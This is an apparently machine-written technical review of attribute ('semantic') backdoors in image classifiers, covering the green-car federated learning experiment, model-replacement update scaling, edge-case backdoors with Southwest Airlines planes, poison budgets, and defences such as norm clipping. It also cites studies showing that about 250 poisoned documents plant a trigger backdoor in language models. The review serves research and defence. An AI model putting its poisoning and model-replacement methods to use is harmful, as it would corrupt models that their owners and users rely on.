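# Image-classifier backdoors triggered by natural object attributes and rare image groups

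## What attribute backdoors are and how their cost is counted

An attribute backdoor is a planted behaviour in an image classifier, a program that assigns each picture one label from a fixed list. The classifier works as its owners expect on most pictures, but when an unaltered picture shows one particular natural attribute, such as green paint on a car, it gives a wrong label that an attacker chose beforehand. Most papers call this a semantic backdoor. Research on these backdoors is a small part of a large field. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2026) still described detecting them as an important problem that had drawn relatively little attention.

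### Learning from labels

A classifier learns from examples. Its developers collect a training set of N images, each with a label, and show them to a neural network, which is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers (its parameters, θ). For each image x the network outputs one probability per possible label. A loss function ℓ scores that output, usually as minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the label y in the dataset, so that a confident wrong answer costs a lot and a confident right one almost nothing. Training then repeats one small correction many thousands of times. It takes a random batch of images, works out which change in the parameters would lower the loss fastest, and makes a little of that change:

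new θ = old θ − η · ∇ℓ(batch, old θ)

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η, the learning rate, sets the step size. Developers keep a separate test set to measure how well the network performs on images it was not trained on. CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark for such experiments, has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes that include cars, birds and frogs.

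Training does not check whether the labels are correct. If the training set pairs green cars with the label "frog", then answering "frog" lowers the loss on those images, and training moves the parameters towards values that produce that answer. *Neural Network Semantic Backdoor Detection and Mitigation* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2024) offers the intuition that units that respond to "green" and units that respond to "wheels" jointly come to support "frog" instead of "car".

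Data poisoning is the deliberate use of this weakness. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020), the attacker adds a set D_p of m labelled images to the clean set D, and the developers unknowingly minimise the loss on the two together. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) lists open datasets, scraped web pages and outside data vendors as the usual sources of poisoned data. Jagielski and colleagues gave the example of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI trained on web pages whose links at least three Reddit users had interacted with, so a few Reddit accounts would have been enough to get a page into the training set.

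### Patterns and attributes

Most research on backdoors concerns the pattern backdoor, which fires only when the attacker adds something to the image. The standard example is BadNets, which Gu and colleagues published in 2017. They put a small patch, called the trigger, on some training images and changed the labels of those images to the target label, the wrong answer that the attacker wants. The network learned to associate the patch with that label and then gave the label to any image with the patch.

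An attacker who uses a pattern backdoor needs access to the training data and later to the picture that the classifier is about to judge. An attribute backdoor does not require control of that picture, because its trigger is something that pictures already contain. In the definition of Sun and colleagues, the attacker chooses a target label and a natural feature, selects images that show the feature, and gives them the target label, without changing any pixels in training or afterwards. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls backdoor attacks the only ones in the literature that require control of both training and test data in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Attribute backdoors do not fit that description, though pattern backdoors do.

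*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of attribute. Some, like a certain car colour, occur in the world without the attacker. Others, like an unusual hat or a pair of glasses that nobody else owns, appear only if the attacker introduces them. In both cases the camera records the trigger as part of the scene, so the attacker doesn't need to edit the digital image. Strangers' cars can trigger a colour backdoor without the attacker choosing or knowing when, whereas an unusual hat lets whoever has it choose when to trigger the backdoor.

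They illustrate why this might matter with an attacker who wants the cameras in cars to read a certain advertisement as a stop sign. To fool an unpoisoned model, the attacker would have to visibly alter hundreds of billboards. With a backdoor, every car that runs the model would make the mistake without any change to the billboards.

Results reported under the name "semantic backdoor" do not always concern the same attack, because researchers define the term differently. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, moved objects that the attacker must place in the scene into the same category as pixel patterns, and kept "semantic" for features that can be present without any action by the attacker. Glasses could fit either category, since an attacker can add them but many people wear them anyway. Berta and colleagues use a narrower meaning. Their attacker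 adds images from outside the task, with little or no overlap with the normal data, to one of the classes. They think an outsider could hardly plant such a backdoor by publishing bad data, so they assume that the model's creator does it. A green car in a dataset of cars is a different case, because it is a rare member of a class that the model should recognize.

### Measuring the damage

Measuring any of these attacks requires specifying which images it should affect. Jagielski and colleagues use a filter function F(x), which equals 1 for images in the targeted group and 0 for all others. The group is a subpopulation, meaning natural inputs that share an attribute or lie close together in a model's internal representation. The attacker can define the function using human annotations ("car, green") or a clustering algorithm.

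Let f be the classifier that clean training would have produced, g the classifier from poisoned training, y the correct label and t the target label. With all probabilities taken over images that neither classifier saw in training, the three main measures are:

target damage = Pr(g(x) ≠ y | F(x) = 1) − Pr(f(x) ≠ y | F(x) = 1)

collateral damage = Pr(g(x) ≠ y | F(x) = 0) − Pr(f(x) ≠ y | F(x) = 0)

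attack success rate = Pr(g(x) = t | F(x) = 1)

Target damage is the rise in error inside the group, and collateral damage is the rise in error outside it. The attack success rate ignores the clean model and measures only how often images in the group get the label the attacker wanted. Suppose the attacker wants green cars labelled as frogs, and the clean classifier gets 10 of 100 unseen green cars wrong. If the poisoned classifier calls 70 of them frogs and gives another 8 some other wrong label, the attack success rate is 70%, and the target damage is 78% minus 10%, or 68 percentage points. An attack could also do heavy target damage with a success rate near zero if the errors were scattered over many labels, and it would still count as successful under the basic definition in Jagielski and colleagues' paper.

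The restriction to unseen images is important because a large network can memorise the pictures it trained on. Success on the poisoned images is therefore poor evidence that the backdoor will work on a new picture of a green car.

*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* defines collateral damage in terms of error, as above, while *(A)iSpy* (2026) reports it as lost precision outside the group. For pattern backdoors, Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, define the attack success rate by applying the trigger to test images and counting how many then receive the target label. A pattern experiment on CIFAR-10 can therefore have up to 10,000 trials, while an attribute experiment is limited to the test images that already show the attribute, which may be only a handful.

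Rarity also explains why ordinary testing misses these backdoors. If the group makes up a fraction β of all inputs, the definitions above give

rise in overall error = β × target damage + (1 − β) × collateral damage

If accuracy on other inputs doesn't fall, misclassifying every member of the group lowers overall accuracy by at most β, the group's share of the data. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) states this bound and gives an example from sound classification. Changing 48 training labels (0.5% of the set) from "truck" to "car" made the classifier label 95.7% of trucks as cars, while overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks were about 3% of the data, so overall accuracy could have fallen by roughly 2.9 points. The absence of any drop suggests that the clean model already misclassified many trucks, or that small gains on other classes offset the loss.

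An attacker has reason to prefer a rare attribute. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that the normal task and the backdoor task require different labels for images that carry the trigger. If those images were a large part of the data, no model could be accurate on both tasks.

### Whom each attack harms

| Attack | Images it harms | Wrong label | Does the attacker edit images at test time? |
|---|---|---|---|
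| Availability | All or most inputs | Any | No |
| Targeted | A few particular images, picked in advance | Usually a chosen one | No |
| Subpopulation | Every member of a natural group, including unseen ones | Any, or a chosen one | No |
| Pattern backdoor | Any image to which the attacker adds the pattern | The target label | Yes |
| Attribute backdoor | Every image that shows the attribute, including unseen ones | The target label | No, though some attackers must bring an object into the scene |

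Several of these rows can be described by what the filter function selects. A filter that selects the whole input space gives an availability attack, and one that selects a single image gives a targeted attack, so Jagielski and colleagues place subpopulation attacks between the two. Both NIST and *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* classify subpopulation attacks as targeted poisoning. The subpopulation and attribute rows look very similar, and it is debatable whether they describe different attacks.

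### Control over training and over labels

In centralized training, one party gathers all the data and trains one model on it, and the attacker can influence the model only through that data. Attackers still differ in strength. In Jagielski and colleagues' paper, the attacker can only add images and never sees the real training set, but has a separate sample of similar data. In Sun and colleagues' paper, the attacker can change the labels of some images already in the set.

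Federated learning hands over much more. A server sends the current model G to a random selection of participants, such as phones. Each trains it on private data and returns the difference between its local model Lᵢ and G, and the server averages what it receives:

new G = G + (η/n) · Σ (Lᵢ − G)

where n is the number of participants overall, η here sets how far each round moves the shared model, and the sum runs over the participants selected for the round. A malicious participant controls its own data, but also its training procedure and the very numbers it sends back. Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured how much that is worth in a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants. To reach 50% accuracy on the planted behaviour, an attacker who manipulated the model updates needed 8 compromised participants, and one who could only poison the data needed 400. A success rate from federated learning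 is therefore weak evidence about what the same images would do in a pooled dataset.

Attacks also differ in whether they need false labels. The simplest attribute backdoor pairs a real, unaltered photograph with a false label, such as a green car labelled "frog". A person who looked at the pair would see the mistake. In clean-label poisoning, every poisoned image keeps a label that looks correct, and the attacker alters the image so that the network learns the wrong association. NIST considers this more realistic where someone other than the attacker does the labelling, and notes that it typically takes more poisoned samples. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), two clean-label pattern attacks reached success rates of only 48.18% and 1.78% when a tenth of the target class was poisoned, so the main experiments poisoned half of it. Abbasi and colleagues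 write that attacks with semantic triggers are often label-consistent, meaning clean-label. That is true of some attacks with accessories or generated images, but not of the green-car type, which works by relabelling.

### Three ways to state the budget

The poison budget is the number of training images that the attacker adds or relabels. Papers report it as a count m, as a share m/N of a dataset of N images, or as a ratio α = m/s, where s is the number of clean training images in the targeted group. Jagielski and colleagues use α, the relative poisoning rate, because their attack adds poison in proportion to the group's size.

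Suppose a training set of 50,000 images contains 30 green cars with correct labels, and an attacker adds 60 more green cars labelled "frog". The added images are only 60/50,000, or 0.12%, of the data, but there are twice as many of them as correctly labelled green cars, so α = 60/30 = 2. Two thirds of the 90 green cars now carry the attacker's label, and a network that followed the majority would classify green cars as frogs. If the group had 3,000 correctly labelled images instead of 30, the same 60 images would still be 0.12% of the data, but α would be 0.02.

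Relabelling takes fewer images than adding new ones, because each relabelled image adds a wrong example and removes a right one. To reach α = 2 in the group of 30, an attacker must add 60 images or relabel 20, which leaves 10 clean ones. If the attacker relabels all 30, or if the training set never held a clean example of the attribute, s is zero and α is undefined. This is normally the case for pattern backdoors, because no clean image carries the attacker's patch.

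Shares are also hard to compare across papers because the denominator varies. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* counts clean-label poison as a fraction of the target class, so its rate of 0.5 would be 5% of a dataset with ten equal classes. Jagielski and colleagues trained on 25,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and reserved the rest for the attacker, so any given number of poisoned images is twice the share it would be with the full training set.

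There is also evidence from language models that a backdoor's success can depend on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size and 100 were too few, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens (the word fragments such models read) for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The trigger was an artificial string, so presumably almost nothing in the clean text contradicted its link to gibberish. When the trigger is a natural attribute, such as a car being green, correctly labelled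 images of green cars do contradict the backdoor. A constant number of poisoned images may then not be enough if the number of those correctly labelled images grows with the dataset.

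## The green-car and racing-stripe experiment on CIFAR-10

The green-car experiment comes from *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, which Bagdasaryan and colleagues released in 2018 and published in 2020 at AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics. They trained an image classifier by federated learning and tried to make it label cars with one chosen feature as birds while classifying everything else correctly. The attacker controlled the data and model updates of one or more participants.

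### Sixty-three photographs of cars

Bagdasaryan and colleagues picked three features that a few cars in CIFAR-10 already had, labelled those cars "bird", and held out three photographs of each kind for testing.

| Feature | Images in CIFAR-10 | Used in the attack | Kept for testing | Uses of each attack image per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green paint | 30 | 27 | 3 | about 7 |
| Racing stripes | 21 | 18 | 3 | about 11 |
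| Vertically striped wall behind the car | 12 | 9 | 3 | about 22 |

The last column follows from how the attacker trained. Each participant the attacker controlled had 640 ordinary images and went through them in batches of 64, with attack images taking 20 of the 64 places in every batch. One pass over the data was therefore ten batches with 200 places for attack images, which the same few photographs had to fill repeatedly. The ordinary images in each batch kept the network accurate on its normal task. The researchers also added random noise to the attack images to help the network generalize beyond them, not to serve as a trigger.

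The experiment divided CIFAR-10's training images unevenly among 100 simulated participants, so that each had its own mixture of classes. In every round, the server picked ten participants at random. An honest participant made two passes over its data before returning an update, while the attacker made six passes at a lower learning rate. The shared network was a lightweight ResNet18, a standard image classifier, with 2.7 million parameters.

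The researchers also made the attack easier by arranging the data so that only the attacker had images with the chosen feature. No honest participant had a green car labeled "car", so the relative poisoning rate α is undefined here. They wrote that the attack still succeeds if honest participants have similar images, but that the shared model loses the backdoor faster.

### Model replacement

An attacker who only trains on bad data has little effect on the shared model in federated learning, because the server averages the result with everyone else's. The server multiplies the difference between each participant's model and the current shared model G by η/n. Here n was 100 and η was 1, so an attacker who submitted a backdoored model X unchanged would have moved G only a hundredth of the way towards X, and honest participants would soon have undone that change.

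Model replacement gets around the averaging by scaling the difference up before submission. Instead of X, the attacker submits

L̃ = (n/η) · (X − G) + G

The server subtracts G, multiplies by η/n, and adds the result to the current model:

new G = G + (X − G) + (η/n) · Σ (Lᵢ − G) ≈ X

where the sum now runs over the honest participants in that round. The scaling factor cancels the server's η/n exactly, so the old model drops out and X takes its place. The approximation holds if the honest updates roughly cancel one another, which they increasingly do as training nears its end. On CIFAR-10 the factor n/η was 100. When the server happened to select several of the attacker's participants in the same round, they split the scaled update between them.

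This attack exploits averaging and has no counterpart in a pooled dataset, because someone who contributes photographs cannot multiply their effect on the network by 100.

### What happened to the backdoor

In the first test, one attacker took part in a single round, with five ordinary rounds before it and 95 after. The share of test pictures that the shared model labelled "bird" immediately rose to almost 100% and then gradually declined, while accuracy on the normal task stayed the same. Data poisoning without the scaling did not introduce the backdoor in this test, as expected for an update with a weight of one hundredth.

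The backdoor's success rate on CIFAR-10 declined unevenly, dropping soon after the attack and then rising again. Bagdasaryan and colleagues attribute this to the attacker's low learning rate, which produces a backdoored model very close to the current one. Most other nearby models have no backdoor, so the honest participants, who take larger steps, first move the shared model away from the backdoored one. But the attack has already shifted the model in the backdoor's direction, and later training tends to restore the backdoor.

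A second test let the attacker control a fixed fraction of the participants for 100 rounds and averaged the attack's success rate over those rounds. With model replacement, an attacker who controlled 1% of participants did as well as a data-poisoning attacker who controlled 20%. The simulation had 100 participants, so the model-replacement attacker controlled one, whom the server selected about once every ten rounds. The data-poisoning attacker controlled 20, and the server selected about two of them in every round.

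The three backdoors differed in how well they lasted. The striped-wall backdoor worked better than the green-car one. The researchers hypothesize that green cars are closer to the honest participants' data, so those participants' updates are more likely to overwrite the backdoor. This hypothesis fits their word-prediction experiments, in which the attacker made a model finish a chosen sentence with a chosen word. The model forgot the backdoor sooner when the sentence was common.

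The comparison between cars and walls is weak evidence for the hypothesis. The two features also differed in their test photographs and in how many images the attacker had, and each of the nine striped-wall photographs appeared in training about three times as often as each of the 27 green cars. A wall also covers much of the background in a 32-by-32-pixel picture, so it may be easier to learn. A proper test would use one feature, vary how many correctly labelled examples of it honest participants had, and measure how long the backdoor lasted. The remark about faster forgetting is consistent with the hypothesis, but honest participants had no correctly labelled examples of the backdoor feature at any point in the main CIFAR-10 experiment.

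### Three photographs, a thousand versions

To measure success, the researchers made 1,000 randomly rotated and cropped versions of the three photographs they had kept back and counted how many the model labelled "bird". All 1,000 show the same three cars, so a rate near 100% shows that the backdoor survives changes in framing, but not that it works on a green car of another make, in another shade, or on another street.

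Three successes in three independent trials are weak evidence about the backdoor's success rate. If the backdoor worked on only half of all new green cars, it would still work on all three of a randomly chosen set one time in eight. At the usual 95% confidence level, three successes out of three rule out only true rates below about 37%, whereas a thousand successes on a thousand different cars would rule out rates below 99.7%.

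Jagielski and colleagues raised a harsher version of this objection. When comparing their subpopulation attack with earlier ones, they listed the federated attack among those that do not generalize, and wrote that such attacks can harm only the specific points for which the attacker generated them. This seems too strong. The three test photographs were not among the attacker's training images, so success on them shows some generalization, unless they closely resembled pictures that the attacker did use. But the experiment's framing implies that the model would misclassify green cars in general, and Jagielski and colleagues are right that the experiment did not establish this.

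The experiment also gives little information about what the network learned. Nine photographs of cars in front of striped walls may share features other than the stripes, such as the lighting or the distance to the car. Bagdasaryan and colleagues did not report false positives, because the model correctly labels pictures of birds as "bird". They could still have counted how many ordinary cars it labeled "bird". Unchanged overall accuracy rules out only a high rate of such errors. Cars are a tenth of CIFAR-10, so mislabeling 2% of them as birds would lower overall accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

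### Why 20% of participants is not 20% of the data

The 20% figure in the comparison with data poisoning is a share of participants, not of training data. The corresponding number of images depends on how one counts them, so the figure doesn't directly show how much training data an attribute backdoor needs without model replacement.

All the attacker's participants used the same photographs. For the green-car backdoor, there were 27, or about 0.05% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. They made up a much larger share of the training, because they filled 20 of the 64 places in each of the attacker's batches. If the data-poisoning participants used the same mix, made up a fifth of each round and trained for as long as everyone else, green cars labelled "bird" filled about 6% of all places (0.2 × 20/64). The size of the attack can therefore be given as 0.05%, 6% or 20%, depending on whether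 one counts distinct images, places in training batches or participants.

In *BackFed*, a set of standardized tests for federated backdoors, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) treat this sharing of images as a flaw in how researchers compare attacks. They found that whether attackers share a dataset greatly affects the effectiveness and durability of attacks that manipulate model updates, because it determines the overall proportion of poisoned samples. They therefore gave each attacker different data.

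The 20% figure could well have been different with another server learning rate, η, even with the same images. With η = 1 and n = 100, each update had a weight of 1/100. With η = 10, the shared model would have moved to the average of the ten submitted models in each round, and a poisoned update would have had a weight of 1/10. Dao and colleagues found that a higher server learning rate made a pattern backdoor more successful during the attack, but also made the model forget it faster once the attack stopped.

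There is a clue in the paper itself that averaging, more than the difficulty of learning an attribute, explains why data poisoning did so badly. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also tried a BadNets-style pixel pattern, which they added to 5 images in each of the attacker's batches of 64. Data poisoning failed completely with it: the success rate stayed at 10%, the level of chance, since a tenth of the pictures are birds anyway. Yet BadNets planted its patch by data poisoning in a centrally trained network, so the failure of data poisoning in this experiment is not good evidence that it would fail on pooled data. (Model replacement did plant the pixel pattern, but the attacker needed 20,000 ordinary images for it. With fewer, the model labelled nearly everything "bird".)

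The pooled budget probably can't be estimated from the federated one, even by correcting for these differences, because some would weaken the attack and others would strengthen it. In a pooled dataset with batches of 64, the 27 green cars would each appear once per pass, or about one in every 29 batches, whereas the federated attacker put 20 attack images in every batch. But the green cars would recur in every pass until training ended, with no averaging to dilute their effect and no long stretches of training without attack images in which the network could forget the backdoor. Measuring the pooled budget requires running the centralized experiment, as Sun and colleagues later did with relabelled green cars.

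Experiments on text also show why the share of participants with poisoned data and the share of data that is poisoned should be reported separately. In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) studied a case in which every participant is honest but some have unknowingly collected poisoned text. They tested two 2023 language models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B, with triggers that included the ordinary word "Firstly". With the poison ratio fixed at 10%, the backdoor's success rate rose from under 1% when a tenth of the participants had poisoned data to over 60% when four tenths did. When Zhao and colleagues spread the poison evenly over all participants, a ratio of only 2% produced a success rate above 70%.

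### How federated research uses the example now

Researchers still use this experiment to define attribute backdoors, but often test other triggers. *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives green cars as its example of a semantic backdoor, but tests one of its defences on CIFAR-10 with a BadNets pattern. Dao and colleagues kept much of the 2018 set-up: CIFAR-10, a ResNet18, 100 participants with ten per round, and 20 poisoned images in each batch of 64. For their main test of model replacement, however, they used a fixed 5-by-5-pixel pattern as the trigger instead of a car's colour.

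Their results show that the famous figure depends heavily on scaling the updates. Model replacement in a single round reached 99.4% success when the server averaged the updates, and 0% when it capped the size of each one, a defence called norm clipping. When attackers controlled a tenth of the participants, joined only when the server happened to select them, and did not scale their updates, success averaged 58.2% over the last 30 rounds of the attack. That is still a serious backdoor, but it took 300 rounds of poisoning.

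*MARS* (Wan, Ning and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few later papers to reuse the original images directly, again labelling cars in front of striped walls as birds. Seven years after the original experiment, the backdoor still succeeded 80% of the time when the server used plain averaging. It succeeded 0% of the time with the paper's defence, which checks each submitted model for signs of a backdoor and discards the suspicious ones. The result is weak evidence of how the attack would work on new cars, since CIFAR-10 has only a dozen such pictures by the original count.

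Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, argue that much of this literature makes unrealistic assumptions in the attacker's favor. These include attackers who choose which rounds to join, a high percentage of malicious participants, and scaled updates, and the paper by Bagdasaryan and colleagues is one of their examples. They calculate that when ten of 100 participants are selected at random each round, an attacker must control at least 71 to have a 99% chance of getting at least four of the ten places. In their own tests under more practical conditions, attacks became less stable and depended more on the dataset, and several that had looked strong lost their effect or visibly reduced the model's normal accuracy.

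The point about timing has limited force against the green-car experiment, since a single selection was enough for model replacement, and one participant in 100 can expect to be selected within about ten rounds. In a system with millions of phones, any one phone would wait far longer. The objection to scaling is more damaging. Bagdasaryan and colleagues assumed that the server uses secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that hides individual updates and so prevents the server from noticing an abnormally large one. Chen and colleagues found that more than half of the industrial platforms they surveyed do not use it. But a server that can see large updates doesn't necessarily reject them. In the same survey, 11 of 14 federated-learning platforms offered no built-in protection against poisoned updates, and most of the 14 relied on simple forms of averaging, so such attacks may be quite realistic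 against the software that people actually install.

Testing has also improved somewhat. Dao and colleagues found that the backdoor in Neurotoxin, a later and widely used federated attack, had been trained and tested on the same data. Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026), in *Color Matters*, checked that no triggered test image overlapped with the triggered training images. They also note that most federated experiments still use synthetic patterns, such as corner patches, as triggers. They instead used masks and sunglasses, which an image-editing model added to photographs of faces. The classifier's task was to identify the person's hair colour. Two of the ten participants were malicious, each with 300 triggered images.

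Their main finding was that a trigger worked better when its colour matched the target label. White sunglasses made the classifier label black hair "blond" 94.1% of the time, compared with 87.9% for black sunglasses. For making it label blond hair "black", black sunglasses worked 96.6% of the time and white ones 93.0%. Masks showed the same pattern, although for the attack on black hair the 7-point gap was smaller than the variation between runs with the black mask, which had a standard deviation of 11.1 points. If this holds for other tasks, the success of an attribute backdoor depends on the pairing of trigger and target label as well as on the trigger. The 2018 experiment used "bird" as the target for all three features, so it cannot show whether green paint would have worked as well, or lasted as long, with the label "ship".

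## Airline planes missing from the training set

A server can easily shrink the enormous updates on which model replacement relies. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, tested two cheap defences and found that they largely stopped the federated backdoors known at the time. One was norm clipping, with a maximum length M for each update Δ:

clipped Δ = Δ / max(1, ‖Δ‖/M)

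Clipping leaves updates shorter than M unchanged and scales longer ones down to length M without changing their direction. The other defence adds a little random noise after clipping.

The test used EMNIST, a collection of handwritten digits by 3,383 people, each of whom became one participant with about 100 images. The server picked 30 participants per round, and the attacker tried to make the model classify certain writers' 7s as 1s. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a length below 2. Limiting update length to 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of normal accuracy, even though an attacker took part in every round and knew the limit. A limit of 5 was too loose to stop the attack on its own, but adding noise helped suppress the backdoor.

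The test by Sun, Kairouz and colleagues was also harder for the attacker than the green-car experiment because honest participants could also have the same kind of image as the attacker, with the correct label, so their training could repair the damage in later rounds. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had given the backdoor images only to the attacker. Even without a defence, the attack weakened once attackers made up less than 1% of participants. It also became harder as the attacker targeted more writers' 7s.

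### Images that nobody else holds

If honest participants erase a backdoor because they hold correctly labelled copies, an attacker can look for images of which they have none. That was the reply of Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*. Their edge-case backdoors target natural inputs that a clean classifier would normally get right, but that are so rare that the training and test sets hardly contain them. Formally, a set of labelled examples D_edge is a p-edge-case set if

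P_X(x) ≤ p for every (x, y) in D_edge

where P_X is the distribution of natural inputs and p is a small positive number. The labels y can be anything, so the attacker is free to choose them. Wang and colleagues exclude p = 0, which would mean inputs that never occur naturally, because those are easier to detect.

The definition doesn't fix a value for p, and nobody knows the true distribution of photographs. Wang and colleagues therefore estimate rarity from a network's internal features. They run ordinary images through a trained classifier and record h(x), the list of numbers that the network computes for each image just before its final output. They then fit a Gaussian mixture, a sum of bell-shaped clusters, with one cluster per class:

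p̂(x) = Σₖ πₖ · N(h(x); μₖ, Cₖ)

Here πₖ is the weight of cluster k, μₖ is its centre and Cₖ is its spread. If a candidate image has a far lower density p̂ than ordinary images, the attacker can treat it as an edge case.

The published density comparison covers handwritten digits. Digits from ARDIS, a dataset taken from old Swedish church records, had much lower densities than digits from MNIST, a standard benchmark. For aircraft, the evidence was instead that CIFAR-10 contains no Southwest Airlines planes. But absence from the training set may not imply low density. If a network already recognizes a Southwest plane as a plane, the plane's features could lie well inside the airplane cluster.

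### Southwest planes labelled "truck"

Wang and colleagues downloaded 245 photographs of Southwest planes from Google Images and shrank them to the size of CIFAR-10's images. They put 196 in the attack set and kept 49 for testing, then added copies of each photograph rotated by 90, 180 and 270 degrees. This gave 784 attack images, all labelled "truck", and 196 test images.

The 784 images equal about 1.6% of CIFAR-10's training set, or 0.4% counting only the original photographs. As with the green cars, α is undefined. Forty-nine test photographs are much better evidence than the three cars in the earlier experiment. If the photographs are independent, success on all 49 would rule out true success rates below about 94%. They may not be entirely independent, because image searches often return several shots of the same plane.

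The simulation divided CIFAR-10 unevenly among 200 participants, ten of whom took part in each round. The participants trained VGG-9, a small and fairly weak nine-layer image classifier that started with 77.68% test accuracy. In the attack most relevant to pooled data, the attacker could choose its local images but had to train exactly as honest participants did, and one attacker every ten rounds was enough to plant the backdoor.

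Wang and colleagues also let the server select attackers at random, with attackers making up 0.5% to 5% of participants. At 0.5%, one participant in 200 was an attacker, and the server would select it about once every 20 rounds. Fewer attackers meant slower progress, but the backdoor still took hold if training went on long enough.

Clipping slowed this data-only attack but did not stop it. Krum and Multi-Krum, which keep only the updates closest to the others, blocked the attack on CIFAR-10. However, attackers who could also tamper with their own training evaded every defence in the study.

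### Why data poisoning worked this time

Data poisoning had failed on CIFAR-10 in the single-round test of 2018. Wang and colleagues suggest that earlier attackers used too few rare images in their local data. The rarity of the planes does not seem to explain the different result, since honest participants in the 2018 test had no green cars either.

The servers also averaged updates differently. Wang and colleagues weighted each selected participant by its share of that round's data:

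new G = G + Σ (nᵢ/n_S) · (Lᵢ − G)

where nᵢ is the number of images that participant i holds and n_S is the total for the selected participants. With ten participants of similar size, a poisoned update had a weight of about 1/10, compared with 1/100 in 2018. Dao and colleagues list inconsistent averaging rules among the reasons why federated results are hard to compare. The contrast between 2018 and 2020 therefore can't show how much rarity helps, and the better evidence comes from changes that Wang and colleagues made within their own experiment.

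The backdoor was weak when the attacker's local dataset contained too few Southwest planes, and also when it contained only Southwest planes. The paper's rule of thumb is that the attacks work well when more than half of the attacker's images are rare "edge cases". This can't be a strict minimum, because the digit experiment mixed 66 rare images with 100 ordinary ones, making only about 40% of them rare. On one task in an appendix, apparently the digits, using only rare images worked slightly better than using a mixture.

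Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that spare capacity helps a network learn a backdoor. Wang and colleagues trained versions of VGG-9 with convolutional layers at half, one and two times the usual width. The wider the network, the more easily it learned the backdoor, and a text classifier followed the same trend. Shrinking the network is a poor defence, though, because it also lowers accuracy on the normal task.

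Wang and colleagues tested this idea most directly by moving some of the Southwest images from the attacker to honest participants and labelling them "airplane". The attacker kept all of the images, half of them or a tenth. In the published version, the correctly labelled images were spread across about 2% of honest participants when the attacker kept half, and about 5% when the attacker kept a tenth. In all five tasks that the paper studied, the backdoor weakened as honest participants got more of the images. With an even split, the attack remained fairly strong.

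This supports the explanation that training on correctly labeled images erases a backdoor, but the test also reduced the number of poisoned images, which may account for some of the decline. If the split covered all 784 attack images, the number of poisoned images fell from 784 to 392 and then to about 78, while the number of correctly labeled copies rose from zero to 392 and then to about 706. The relative poisoning rate, α, went from undefined to 1 and then to about 0.11. An experiment that kept the poisoned images fixed and added correctly labeled copies would separate the two effects.

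How often participants take part also matters. Two per cent of 200 participants is about four people, and at least one of them would take part roughly every five or six rounds, while the attacker took part every ten. So the backdoor survived some regular correction. Pooled training has no such gaps between corrections. There is also a theoretical argument, specific to pooled data, that rare groups should be easy to poison.

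### Old sevens and Cretan dress

The digit experiment comes closest to directly answering Sun, Kairouz and colleagues. It used the same EMNIST setting of 3,383 participants, with 30 per round, and the attacker again wanted 7s classified as 1s. But the 7s came from ARDIS, a dataset of digits handwritten by Swedish priests in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, so honest participants had no similar images. The attacker needed only 66 of these images.

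For ImageNet, a dataset of about a million photographs in 1,000 classes, Wang and colleagues collected pictures of people in traditional Cretan dress. They used 67 photographs for the attack and 33 for testing, with rotated copies of each, and picked the target label at random. A network called VGG-11 learned the backdoor in a simulation with 1,000 participants. The correct label is less clear here, since ImageNet's classes are mostly animals and objects. Such a backdoor could harm one small group of people, because all its errors would fall on them.

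### What the theorems cover

Wang and colleagues also tried to prove that backdoors of this kind are hard to avoid. Their main theorem starts from adversarial examples, which are images with a small alteration that makes a classifier give a wrong answer. Suppose that for every image in D_edge there is an alteration of length less than ε that produces the attacker's label. Then, under certain conditions, someone can change the weights W of a single layer so that the network gives that label to the unaltered images in D_edge and keeps all its answers on the ordinary images D. The necessary change is small:

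‖W′ − W‖ ≤ ε · √|D_edge| / ρ

Here W′ is the changed layer, |D_edge| is the number of attack images, and ρ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of the layer's inputs for every image. A small ρ means the inputs for some images are close to linear combinations of the inputs for others.

The proof is short. Let h be what the layer receives for an image, and h̃ what it would receive for the altered version. The attacker looks for a change Δ = W′ − W such that

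Δh = 0 for every ordinary image

Δh = W(h̃ − h) for every attack image

Ordinary images then give the same output as before, and each attack image gives the output that its altered version used to give. These conditions are linear equations, which always have a solution if the vectors h are linearly independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others.

That condition is hard to meet because the layer needs at least as many inputs as there are images. CIFAR-10 and the Southwest planes together contain more than 50,000 images, while the final layers of VGG-9 have 512 inputs. The theorem also assumes a fully connected network with weight matrices of norm at most 1, so it does not cover VGG-9, which consists mostly of convolutional layers.

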